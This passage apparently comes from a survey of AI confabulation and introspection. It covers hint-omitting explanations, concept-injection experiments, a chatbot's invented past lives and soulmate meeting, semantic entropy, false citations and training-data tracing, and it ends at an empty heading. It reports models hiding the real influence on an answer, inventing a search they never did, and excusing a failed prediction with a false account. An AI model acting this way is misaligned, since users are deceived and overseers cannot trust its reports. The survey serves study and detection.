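Newer reasoning models write at length before they answer, and some keep this text, known as thinking tokens, separate from the answer the user sees. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, cites a 2026 test of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues. Acknowledgements of a planted signal appeared in the thinking tokens 87.5 per cent of the time, but in the answers only 28.6 per cent of the time.

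If both figures cover the same answers, in at least 59 per cent of cases the working text mentioned the signal and the version shown to the user left it out. Such an explanation misleads the user, but it doesn't fit the definition of confabulation very well. There was no gap in knowledge, because the model had already written down the relevant information.

The 87.5 per cent figure may not hold for other hints and models. According to the overview, models in other tests used planted hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. When a trace does mention that a hint favours option B, this shows that the model processed the hint, but not how much the hint contributed to the answer.

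### Claims of independent knowledge

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment, from May 2026, used planted falsehoods instead of hints. It paired each of 200 factual questions with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong film director. Half the questions were about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, and half were about obscure subjects. When one of the eight models repeated the wrong answer, the source was usually obvious because the document was in the context, but the model sometimes claimed to have known the answer independently.

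A program searched the 2,263 answers that followed the document. It looked for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training" within two sentences of the false claim, with no credit to the document. It flagged 3.6 per cent of answers for DeepSeek R1, 15.2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, and between 4.2 and 6.2 per cent for each of the other six models.

These rates are upper bounds, because a manual review found that about 40 per cent of the flags were false alarms, mostly cases in which a model used such language while assessing the document. Jeripity Venkata puts the corrected rate for Llama at about 9 per cent. The program flagged about 150 answers across all eight models, which would leave roughly 90 real cases, or 4 per cent.

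The bounds account only for false alarms, but the search could also miss claims that were worded differently. More importantly, about two thirds of the answers came from a prompt that told the model to rely only on the document, which gave it little reason to claim knowledge of its own. The rate may be a good deal higher when someone asks what the model itself knows.

In one case, Llama received a document that wrongly connected The Hague with Douglas County. It replied that it had "found" a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. No such village exists, and Llama never looked it up. For someone trying to trace a statement, the invented search is worse than the invented village, because it makes the document's claim appear to have support from a second source.

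In 71 cases in the experiment, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under another. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the model's two explanations, then measured their similarity using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity averaged 0.784 for opposite answers, compared with 0.817 for matching answers and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Tsutomu Seki is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and teaches guitar, both when it accepted the claim that he was a politician and when it rejected it.

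The high similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because two texts about one man will share facts, and similarity measures often don't reflect the difference that a "not" makes. A reader who saw only the facts about Seki couldn't have predicted which conclusion would follow, so those facts can't fully explain either conclusion.

The models' ratings of their own confidence were slightly more informative. On obscure subjects, models gave higher ratings when they had known the right answer before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. This is evidence of a very small amount of self-knowledge.

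### When a system relies on its own explanation

A false explanation can do further damage if the model reads it later. Some agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) write a note after each failure about what went wrong and read it on the next attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) analysed logs of such an agent doing simulated household tasks using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old.

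In 16 of the 50 tasks that required at least one note, the agent kept writing nearly the same note. It never named the right object in the 121 notes from these tasks. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions again before every attempt. Each false note became a source for the next, much as Anthropic's sample hippo did for a web page.

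Dixit and colleagues selected these tasks because the notes repeated, so zero out of 121 is not a general error rate. The newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time but completed only two of the 16 tasks, the same number GPT-3.5 Turbo completed without notes.

The researchers also replaced the agent's open-ended diagnosis with a program that copied failed actions from the log. The notes then named the right object in 134 of 156 cases, and the agent completed three tasks. The new prompt also restated the task next to the failures, which could have made the right object easier to name. The number of completed tasks barely rose, so most of these failures had causes that better notes couldn't fix.

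### Concepts injected into the model

Hints in a prompt can reveal that a model's explanation leaves out a cause, but they can't show that an accurate explanation draws on the model's internal state. The model could mention a hint because it had reread the prompt. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore put the cause inside the model, where no text would reveal it.

He first isolated the activation pattern for a concept by subtraction:

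*v* = *a*(concept) − *a*(baseline),

where *a*(concept) is the model's activation for a prompt about that concept and *a*(baseline) is its average activation for prompts about other things. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while it was answering. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked the model whether it noticed one.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. In one trial the model denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only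 then reported an injection.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. To test whether the injection just made the model more likely to say "yes", he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". It didn't say "yes" more often. He also tested whether the injection pushed the model to mention the concept, with a claim of detection as the easiest way to do it. When he changed the prompt so that the model could name any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model detected any of them, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100.

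The model still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Its successful reports also contained details that nobody can verify, such as calling the injected concept "overly intense". When Lindsey injected random patterns, the model sometimes reported words such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", which he suspects it made up. A single answer can therefore correctly report that something has changed but invent an account of what changed.

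Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary question about an output. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. In its next reply, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations preceding that word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

The model's judgment thus depended partly on activations from before the output, which is evidence against the premise that the question comes too late. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise reports that open models can detect an earlier injection, in experiments where the models wrote nothing while the injection was active. But the bread experiment also induced a false self-explanation. The model hadn't chosen the word in either version, yet it claimed that it had when its activations contained the right pattern.

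### Introspection, or reading the prompt?

Other apparent successes at introspection may require only information in the prompt. In one kind of test, researchers group sentences by the activations they produce in a model, then show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Success might suggest that the model can inspect its own activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of the sentences, before any layer of the model had processed them. The classifiers did as well as the model or better. The model's success also depended on the labels reflecting a meaningful difference between the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always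 choosing the most common label.

They found the same problem in a test of how models resolve conflicts between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. They measured how strongly the true and false answers each registered across the model's layers, and the models had to sort cases into three levels of strength. The classifier saw only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

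| Model | Strength to predict | The model about itself | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | True answer | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | True answer | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 42 | 50 |

The comparison favors the classifier, which trained on up to 450 examples, while the models were given 30. But it shows that the names alone contain enough information to get these scores, so the scores aren't evidence of introspection.

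This criticism doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, because the prompt was the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues accept this but object that a model might notice only that something is unusual, without representing that someone has altered its activations. To test this, they added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept.

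Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had detected real injections with few false alarms, but they also often classified the "obsessed" prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulation of the prompt" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly replied that nobody had intervened. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the original result, but they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

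*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues, based on tens of thousands of trials with a Qwen and a Llama model, that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did name the concept in its successful trials, so it may be able to do more than detect an anomaly. But detection alone would be of little help to someone who asks why a model used a particular word, because that question is about the content.

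Evidence from inside the models makes it harder to dismiss the detection as a fluke. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it in open models to two stages. Some features respond to the injection, and these suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The arrangement resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where the model locates it.

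Base models lack the two-stage mechanism, and the ones Lindsey tested couldn't distinguish injections from control trials. Post-training therefore seems to create the ability or bring it out. Lindsey told Transformer, in *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, that the ability had emerged without training, presumably meaning training for this particular task. If so, a model's reports can become linked to its internal state even when nobody directly rewards that link.

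### Describing a trained habit

Models may be better at describing their general habits than at explaining a single output. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify using random weights for different features. A model might learn to give a flat's price seven times as much weight as its size. When asked, the models reported their weights accurately.

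Random weights make this good evidence, because the models couldn't have learned the right numbers from human explanations in the training text and must have learned them from the fine-tuning. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may come from stored knowledge, so a model might state its weights correctly without observing how it uses them in a particular decision. Such a report would be enough for a user who wants to know about a general bias, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose a particular flat.

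In an earlier experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did this better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain. However, Singh and colleagues note that it could have made these predictions by simulating its own responses, which doesn't require knowing why it would respond that way.

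At least one comparison found no advantage for the model's own account. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reasonably calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

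Training can improve some self-reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding a trained vector to the activations increased the detection of injected concepts by 75 per cent, even for concepts not used in training, without meaningfully increasing false alarms. So language models' self-reports don't have to remain disconnected from their computation.

Training models to give accurate reasons for everyday outputs is harder. In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the weights or injected the concept. When a user asks why a model picked one metaphor over another, there is usually no verified explanation to reward. Training on explanations that merely seem right could make confabulation more convincing.

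### Invented lives

A model has even less to report about its own past, because it has no childhood, family or former job, though it has learned from millions of texts by people who have had them. Chen (July 2026) measured how often a model invents a personal history in conversation in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*.

In the main test, users described a personal experience and invited the model to share one of its own. A reasoning model made up a past for itself in 39 per cent of its reasoning traces and 36 per cent of its replies. It invented pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a particular mother. The rate was 22 per cent under a plain assistant prompt, so an assigned persona can't explain all of the invention.

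These rates apply only to conversations that invite such stories. In Chen's first attempt, users pressed the model for support but didn't ask about its experiences, and the rate was about zero. The 22 per cent figure also comes from a single model, so it may not hold for other chatbots.

Telling the model not to claim a personal past reduced the rate of such claims from 39 to 1 per cent, while an unrelated rule had no comparable effect. The model could therefore avoid inventing a past, but didn't always do so without being told.

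Some of these replies might be harmless if the user had asked the assistant to play a character. But someone who tells an assistant about a bereavement and reads that it also lost someone could easily take the reply as sincere, so it counts as an assertion under the test that separates role-play from confabulation.

The line is harder to draw with Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who was using ChatGPT to help with her scripts. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2025 the chatbot told her it had been with her "through lifetimes" as her scribe. It also said she was 42,000 years old and had owned a feminist bookshop in 1949 with a soulmate she had known in 87 earlier lives. Chat logs Small shared with CBS News describe thousands of past lives, including a French cabaret singer and an Egyptian priestess.

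The chatbot then made a checkable prediction that Small would meet her soulmate on 27 April at a nature reserve with a bench overlooking the sea. She visited beforehand and found no bench. The chatbot replied that it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that nobody came.

The correction was itself a false self-explanation. Getting a location "slightly wrong" requires some information about the right one, and the chatbot had none because there was no meeting. The new beach made the story fit what Small had seen and made an invention look like a small mistake about a real event.

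Small says that she never asked for role-play or told the chatbot that she had lived before. But she had been writing fiction with it, and she told NPR that she believes in past lives and has long been interested in New Age ideas. Either could have influenced the conversation without her asking. How the story began is unclear from the published accounts. NPR saw transcripts of the invitation to the beach, but the account of the first messages comes from Small's memory.

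The chatbot's later claims are harder to explain as role-play. Small says that she repeatedly asked whether the claims were real, and that the chatbot never backed down. Her question stepped outside any role-play, so when the chatbot insisted that the story was real, it was presenting the past lives as fact, even if they had begun as role-play.

Asking the same chatbot in the same conversation was also a poor way to check. Small was spending more than ten hours a day with it, so by then its context included much of the story. Chen's other experiments, on small open models, suggest that the effect of such a context can last. Once a conversation had established the model as the user's main emotional support, the model kept to that position even after Chen removed the instruction that started it. Further neutral conversation didn't undo a shift in the model's position, but deleting the turns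 that had caused it did. Chen measured the model's attitude to the user, not the truth of its claims, so the parallel is loose, but the results are a reason to ask in a new conversation that contains none of the old one.

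## Checking an origin account against outside evidence

A new conversation clears the old story from a chatbot's context, but the model may invent the same story again. To find out whether an origin account is true, we need evidence that doesn't come from the model. Five checks cover most of what someone can do without access to the model or its training data:

1. Split the account into claims that could be true or false separately.
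2. Ask the question about ten times, each time in a fresh session with memory and web search turned off, and then ask it in other words. Note which claims change.
3. Ask the same question about an invented name of the same kind, after searching to make sure that nobody uses that name.
4. Find the earliest source for each claim, and see whether later sources have evidence of their own or just repeat it.
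5. Open every citation. Check that the source exists, that it supports this particular claim, and that its author didn't get the claim from a language model.

Web search should be off for the second check. If a chatbot finds the same page ten times, it will probably give the same answer each time, and that agreement shows only that the page is easy to find.

The invented name in the third check is a control. If the model gives it a homeland and a century too, its fluent answer about the real name isn't evidence of knowledge. If the model declines to answer about the control but answers about the real name, it probably has some information about the real name, though that information could be wrong. The control should look as plausible as the real name. Both questions should use the same wording, because wording made a large difference in the test with false Persian idioms. Several controls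 are better than one, because a model that usually invents an answer will sometimes decline.

### The five checks applied to Leilan

In output from the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003, Leilan is the patron goddess of Uruk. That account contains three claims: that Leilan is a goddess, that she comes from Mesopotamia, and that Uruk was her city.

Watkins had in effect already done the second check. The goddess and Mesopotamia were fairly stable details in his 500 completions of "Leilan is the archetype of", appearing in 93 and 87 per cent of them. But the city varied in answers to other prompts, and Leilan was a man in some tales.

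Nobody did the third check, which was to have the model complete the same sentence for several made-up women's names. If 90 per cent of those answers had also mentioned goddesses, the word "archetype" would have been enough to explain the first claim. If only 20 per cent had, the model must have associated something more specific with Leilan.

The fourth check leads to the archaeological site in Syria and the character in *Puzzle & Dragons*, which both predate GPT-3's answers, but not to any Mesopotamian goddess called Leilan.

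GPT-3 cited no sources, so the fifth check did not apply at the time. But a chatbot with web search could now cite Watkins's April 2023 article for the claim about Uruk. The article exists and contains the claim, so the citation would pass the first two parts of the check. It would fail the third part because Watkins was quoting GPT-3.

The first claim is therefore roughly true of a character in a game, and the other two have no known source older than GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 most likely invented them, though an earlier source could still turn up in a document nobody has searched. Someone who had only repeated the question would have been too confident in the claim about Mesopotamia.

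### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the comparison of repeated answers into a number. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Their method therefore works on meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues took ten answers at a temperature of 1.
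2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 made these judgements.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where the sum runs over the groups and *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*. With access to the model's token probabilities, a program can estimate *P*(*c*) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. For a closed chatbot, *P*(*c*) is simply the share of the answers in that group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

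Suppose we ask a chatbot ten times where a surname comes from. Four answers trace it to a village in Normandy, three to a Norse nickname, two to a Flemish trade and one to a saint. The semantic entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten answers with different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30.

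In one example, a Llama 2 model answered that the protein STARD10 regulates a pathway called mTOR. On other attempts, it said the protein organises the cell's skeleton, controls the exchange of genes in reproduction, or breaks down lipids. STARD10 actually carries lipids. The answers differed in meaning, so the method rightly flagged them. But it wrongly flagged answers about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, because it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups.

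Semantic entropy did fairly well in its original tests on five sets of questions and six models. It gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 79 per cent of the time. Researchers call this measure AUROC, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Entropy computed from wordings instead of meanings reached 69 per cent, as did a classifier trained on the model's activations.

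Biographies needed an extra step, since two accounts of the same life can differ only in whether they begin with the family or the career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online, and split the results into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, 150 claims is a small sample, and all the models in these experiments are now several generations old.

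### Stable falsehoods

A falsehood that the model repeats every time has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a well-known truth. This can happen when the model has learned a common misconception, a search tool keeps returning the same bad page, or the temperature is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If we sort the 500 answers about Leilan only by whether they mention Mesopotamia, the entropy is about 0.39 nats, well below the 1.28 nats for the surname.

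*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compares four main types of error detector, including some that don't rely on repeated answers, and reports that all four did significantly worse on errors that the model makes consistently.

Whether these stable errors count as confabulations depends on the definition. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it in much the same way. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) reserves it for errors that persist. Yarin Gal co-wrote both this paper and Farquhar's.

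Kim and colleagues start with a question the model answered wrongly. They reword it up to 30 times without adding hints, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they label it uncertainty. They call it a confabulation only if the model is confidently wrong every time, even if its wrong answers differ.

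The table compares the two definitions with the broader idea of an invention that fills a gap in knowledge.

| Case | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Invention that fills a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 gives three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday | Confabulation | Confabulation, if no version brings out the right date or any doubt | Yes |
| A model names the right target of the drug sotorasib on some attempts and a wrong one on others | Confabulation, when wrong | Semantic illusion | Only if it is guessing |
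| A model repeats a misconception from its training text, however the question is worded | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | No |
| A model gives the same invented word history every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Yes |

Farquhar's definition suits someone who doesn't know the right answer, because they can still measure how much the model's answers vary. A test based on it can detect the birthdays that change between answers but will miss the word history that stays the same. Kim's definition counts the word history as confabulation, but applying it requires knowing the right answer in advance. Researchers can do this when sorting errors on a benchmark, but a person looking up an unfamiliar name can't. Kim's definition also doesn't distinguish an invention from a misconception that the model learned.

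Kim's test can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that picks birthdays at random has about an 8 per cent chance of getting the right date at least once in 30 attempts, but one that guesses between two drug targets will almost certainly be right at least once in ten. In the experiments, a Gemma model answered the typical question in the "semantic illusion" group correctly for only 17 per cent of its rewordings, and a Llama model for 13 per cent, so some of those correct answers may have been luck.

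In their results, 36 per cent of the wrong answers counted as confabulations when the prompt did not invite doubt. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced the share to 4 per cent, mostly because the model then expressed doubt at least once. It is therefore worth including such an instruction in some of the repeated questions.

### What newer detectors achieve

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, published between 2021 and 2025, on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. On average, the seven methods that detect errors from signs of uncertainty missed 34 per cent of the confabulations. They missed 50 per cent of those the models still produced when invited to say "I don't know", though the results varied widely from method to method. Detectors that used the model's internal activations did best on confabulations,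 but users of closed models can't apply them. Detectors that looked for doubt in the model's words did worst.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, looked for a method that needs only one question and one answer. He turned both into embeddings and measured the angles between them. When he added a source document as a third point, the average AUROC was about 80 per cent on a set of errors written by ChatGPT. This figure isn't comparable with Farquhar's 79 per cent, because the errors were different and Marín's method used the source document.

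Marín also defines confabulation as an answer outside the range of plausible responses to the question. He argues that angles can't distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, since both answers fit the question equally well, and he classes "Sydney" as a factual error instead. This kind of test helps less as inventions become more plausible, so an invented etymology that names a real language and a likely root could also escape detection.

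### Citations that don't exist

When a chatbot cites a web page for its account of where something came from, the page may not exist or may not support the claim. Recent measurements suggest that citing a real page that doesn't support the claim is now much more common than citing one that doesn't exist.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems from 2024 and 2025 that could search the web. If a link was dead, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3 and 13 per cent of their links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in its "deep research" mode, which writes long reports. Ten per cent of the links from OpenAI's equivalent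 were dead, but about two thirds of those were to pages that had once existed.

The archive lacks some real pages, so the method can wrongly count a link as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless think their rates are more likely too low than too high. They also built a tool that lets a model check its own links in this way. The tool cut the share of broken links to below 1 per cent for three newer models, including GPT-5.1, whose share had been 16 per cent.

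Invented links seem rarer in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1 to 2 per cent of cited links were invented. The two studies used different systems and different questions, so the lower figure isn't proof of progress.

An invented academic reference can include a link to a real paper. In *Study* (2025), Mallett describes research at Deakin University in which ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on mental health, with 176 references. It had invented 35 of them, and 64 of the real ones contained errors. Nearly all the invented references came with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and 64 per cent of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated topics. A working link therefore isn't enough to confirm a reference,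 and the title and authors need checking too. Mallett doesn't mention whether ChatGPT could search the web.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Several studies from 2026 compared claims with their cited sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write research reports with links. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved biomedical questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and compared statements in its AI Overviews with the pages they cited.

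| Study | Source exists or link works | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, eleven commercial models | 94–100% | 39–77% |
| *OpenBioRQ*, three open models | Nearly all, except for one model | 37% fully, 47% in part |
| Agnoli and colleagues, AI Overviews | Not measured | About 57% |

One AI Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice. A further fifth of all the statements Agnoli and colleagues examined were factual claims with no citation.

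An unsupported claim may still be true, and it may still have a real source. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how accurate an AI Overview was and how well its citations supported it. Amani and colleagues found that, on three of the four platforms, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims matched pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports that the quotes Claude Opus 5 attached to its clinical claims supported 37 per cent of them, but the figure rose to 85 per cent with other passages that the model had processed. In such cases the claim has a real textual origin but the wrong citation. At least another 15 to 20 per cent of the claims in Amani and colleagues' study matched no retrieved page, and these were the least accurate.

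The percentages also depend on the checker. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, two automatic checkers judged the same 2,000 claims. One found 28.8 per cent of them unsupported and the other 11 per cent, but only 8.7 per cent were found unsupported by both. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the beginning of a source makes the rate of unsupported claims several times too high. Onweller and colleagues used only the first 5,000 characters of a page to check whether it was relevant. If they did the same when they checked facts, their models' scores are too low.

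That wouldn't easily explain another of their results, that more searching was associated with worse citations. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and were on topic, so a long report with a hundred such links may need more checking than a short answer with two.

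### Sources that come from a model

A source can exist and support the claim but be worthless as evidence if its author took the claim from a chatbot, as happened with Gustav the hippo. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates how often AI search engines cite text that a model wrote. For health questions, the share ranged from 2.3 per cent of ChatGPT's citations to 7.6 per cent of Microsoft Copilot's. These figures are rough because programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes. They also leave out articles that people wrote themselves but that repeat a model's claim.

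Several pages that agree may come from a single author. *GEOHunter* (2026) traces a network that publishes promotional pages for AI assistants to find. Every assistant in the study cited pages from the network. These made up between 4.5 and 20 per cent of the cited pages, depending on how strictly the researchers assigned pages to the network. Ten such pages would count as one source in the fourth check.

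Old sources are the best protection against a chatbot's inventions. A scanned book or an archived page from before 2020 is very unlikely to contain any, because hardly anyone was publishing model-written text then. It may still contain human errors, as old word histories often do.

### Asking the model to check itself

Asking "Are you sure?" is quicker than any of these checks, but it gives the model no new information about the claim. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen model with access to tools made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 cases. The model corrected all 33 when it then received evidence that ruled out its claim, but none when it received a reply with no information.

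The reply in that experiment may not have been a question such as "Are you sure?". Such a question might also push a model to withdraw a correct answer just because the user sounds doubtful. The experiment covered 33 cases from one model, so the true rate of change could be as high as about 9 per cent. But the result fits the biography test, in which asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true worked less well than comparing its repeated answers. It also fits the finding that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it knew names it didn't know.

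Asking a model where it read something is unreliable when it has answered from its parameters, because it keeps no record of its sources and may invent a reference. With web search, the question has a correct answer because the system records the pages it retrieved, but the model's citation may not match that record. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss of what happens inside a model that answers from retrieved text. They found that whether the model cites a passage is separable from whether its statement came from that passage.

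A better follow-up is to give the model a specific piece of evidence, such as a list of the patron gods of Mesopotamian cities. The model may then correct its account, but its agreement isn't further evidence. Chatbots don't reliably pick up published corrections without such help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims both before and after it wrote about those claims.

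## Tracing an output back to its training

OLMo is a language model whose training text is publicly available. When it wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle dated from the 1962 World's Fair, a search of that text found the same words in at least ten documents. Such a search can show which training documents contain a statement (its textual origin), but other methods are needed to find out what made the model write it (its causal origin).

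Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use "attribution" for both tasks. They call a source corroborative if it supports the statement, whether or not the model trained on it. They call it contributive if it is a training document that influenced the output, whatever its subject. A document can be both, and they suggest, for example, that a model has memorised a text if the text matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it.

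### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace, the program that found the Space Needle documents, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes OLMo. It searches everything OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on, including the post-training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). That is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to read through for each answer, so OLMoTrace uses an index called infini-gram.

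The index relies on a suffix array, which *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) explains with the text "aabaca". A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text, so this text has six. In alphabetical order they are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The array stores only their starting positions: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other in this order, like words in a dictionary. A program can therefore find every occurrence of a string by repeatedly halving the list, and a list of 4.6 trillion entries needs only about 42 halvings. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo's training text.

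OLMoTrace then processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest exact match that starts at each token of the answer. It drops matches that lie inside longer ones, break off in the middle of a word or run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most unusual matches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training text, so long matches with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
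3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing the rarer words of the question and answer.

For an average answer of 458 tokens, this takes about four and a half seconds.

### What a match shows

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output or as evidence for it. Short matches in particular mean little, because people write many short phrases that match text they have never read. The infini-gram researchers compared human-written documents with a collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing anything from it that overlapped heavily with those documents. At a typical point in the documents, the preceding six tokens still appeared in sequence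 somewhere in the collection.

A long match is much better evidence that the model was trained on those words, but, as with the Harry Potter passages, it doesn't identify which document influenced the output. If a thousand pages contain the sentence about the Space Needle, the user sees ten picked at random. The matching page may not be where the words originated, either. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is better known from the 2012 film *The Hobbit*, which the fan may have been quoting.

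A match also does not show that the source endorses the claim. For example, GPT-3's statement about Leilan and Uruk would match Watkins's article, which quotes the statement as an invention.

Finding no match is also inconclusive, because the training text may make the same claim in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of this problem on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts an exact match, much as a paraphrase does in a sentence. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name, but in longer ones it found only short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

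An invented statement will usually match the training text only in pieces. OLMoTrace might find "and Other Topics in" or "Online Algorithms" in thousands of documents, but not the false thesis title that combines them. If a long and distinctive claim has no full match, and a search for its key names doesn't turn up a paraphrase, that is fairly good evidence of invention, and certainly better evidence than an unsuccessful web search. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's training text, a search of this kind could have shown what it contained about Leilan.

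### Estimating a document's influence

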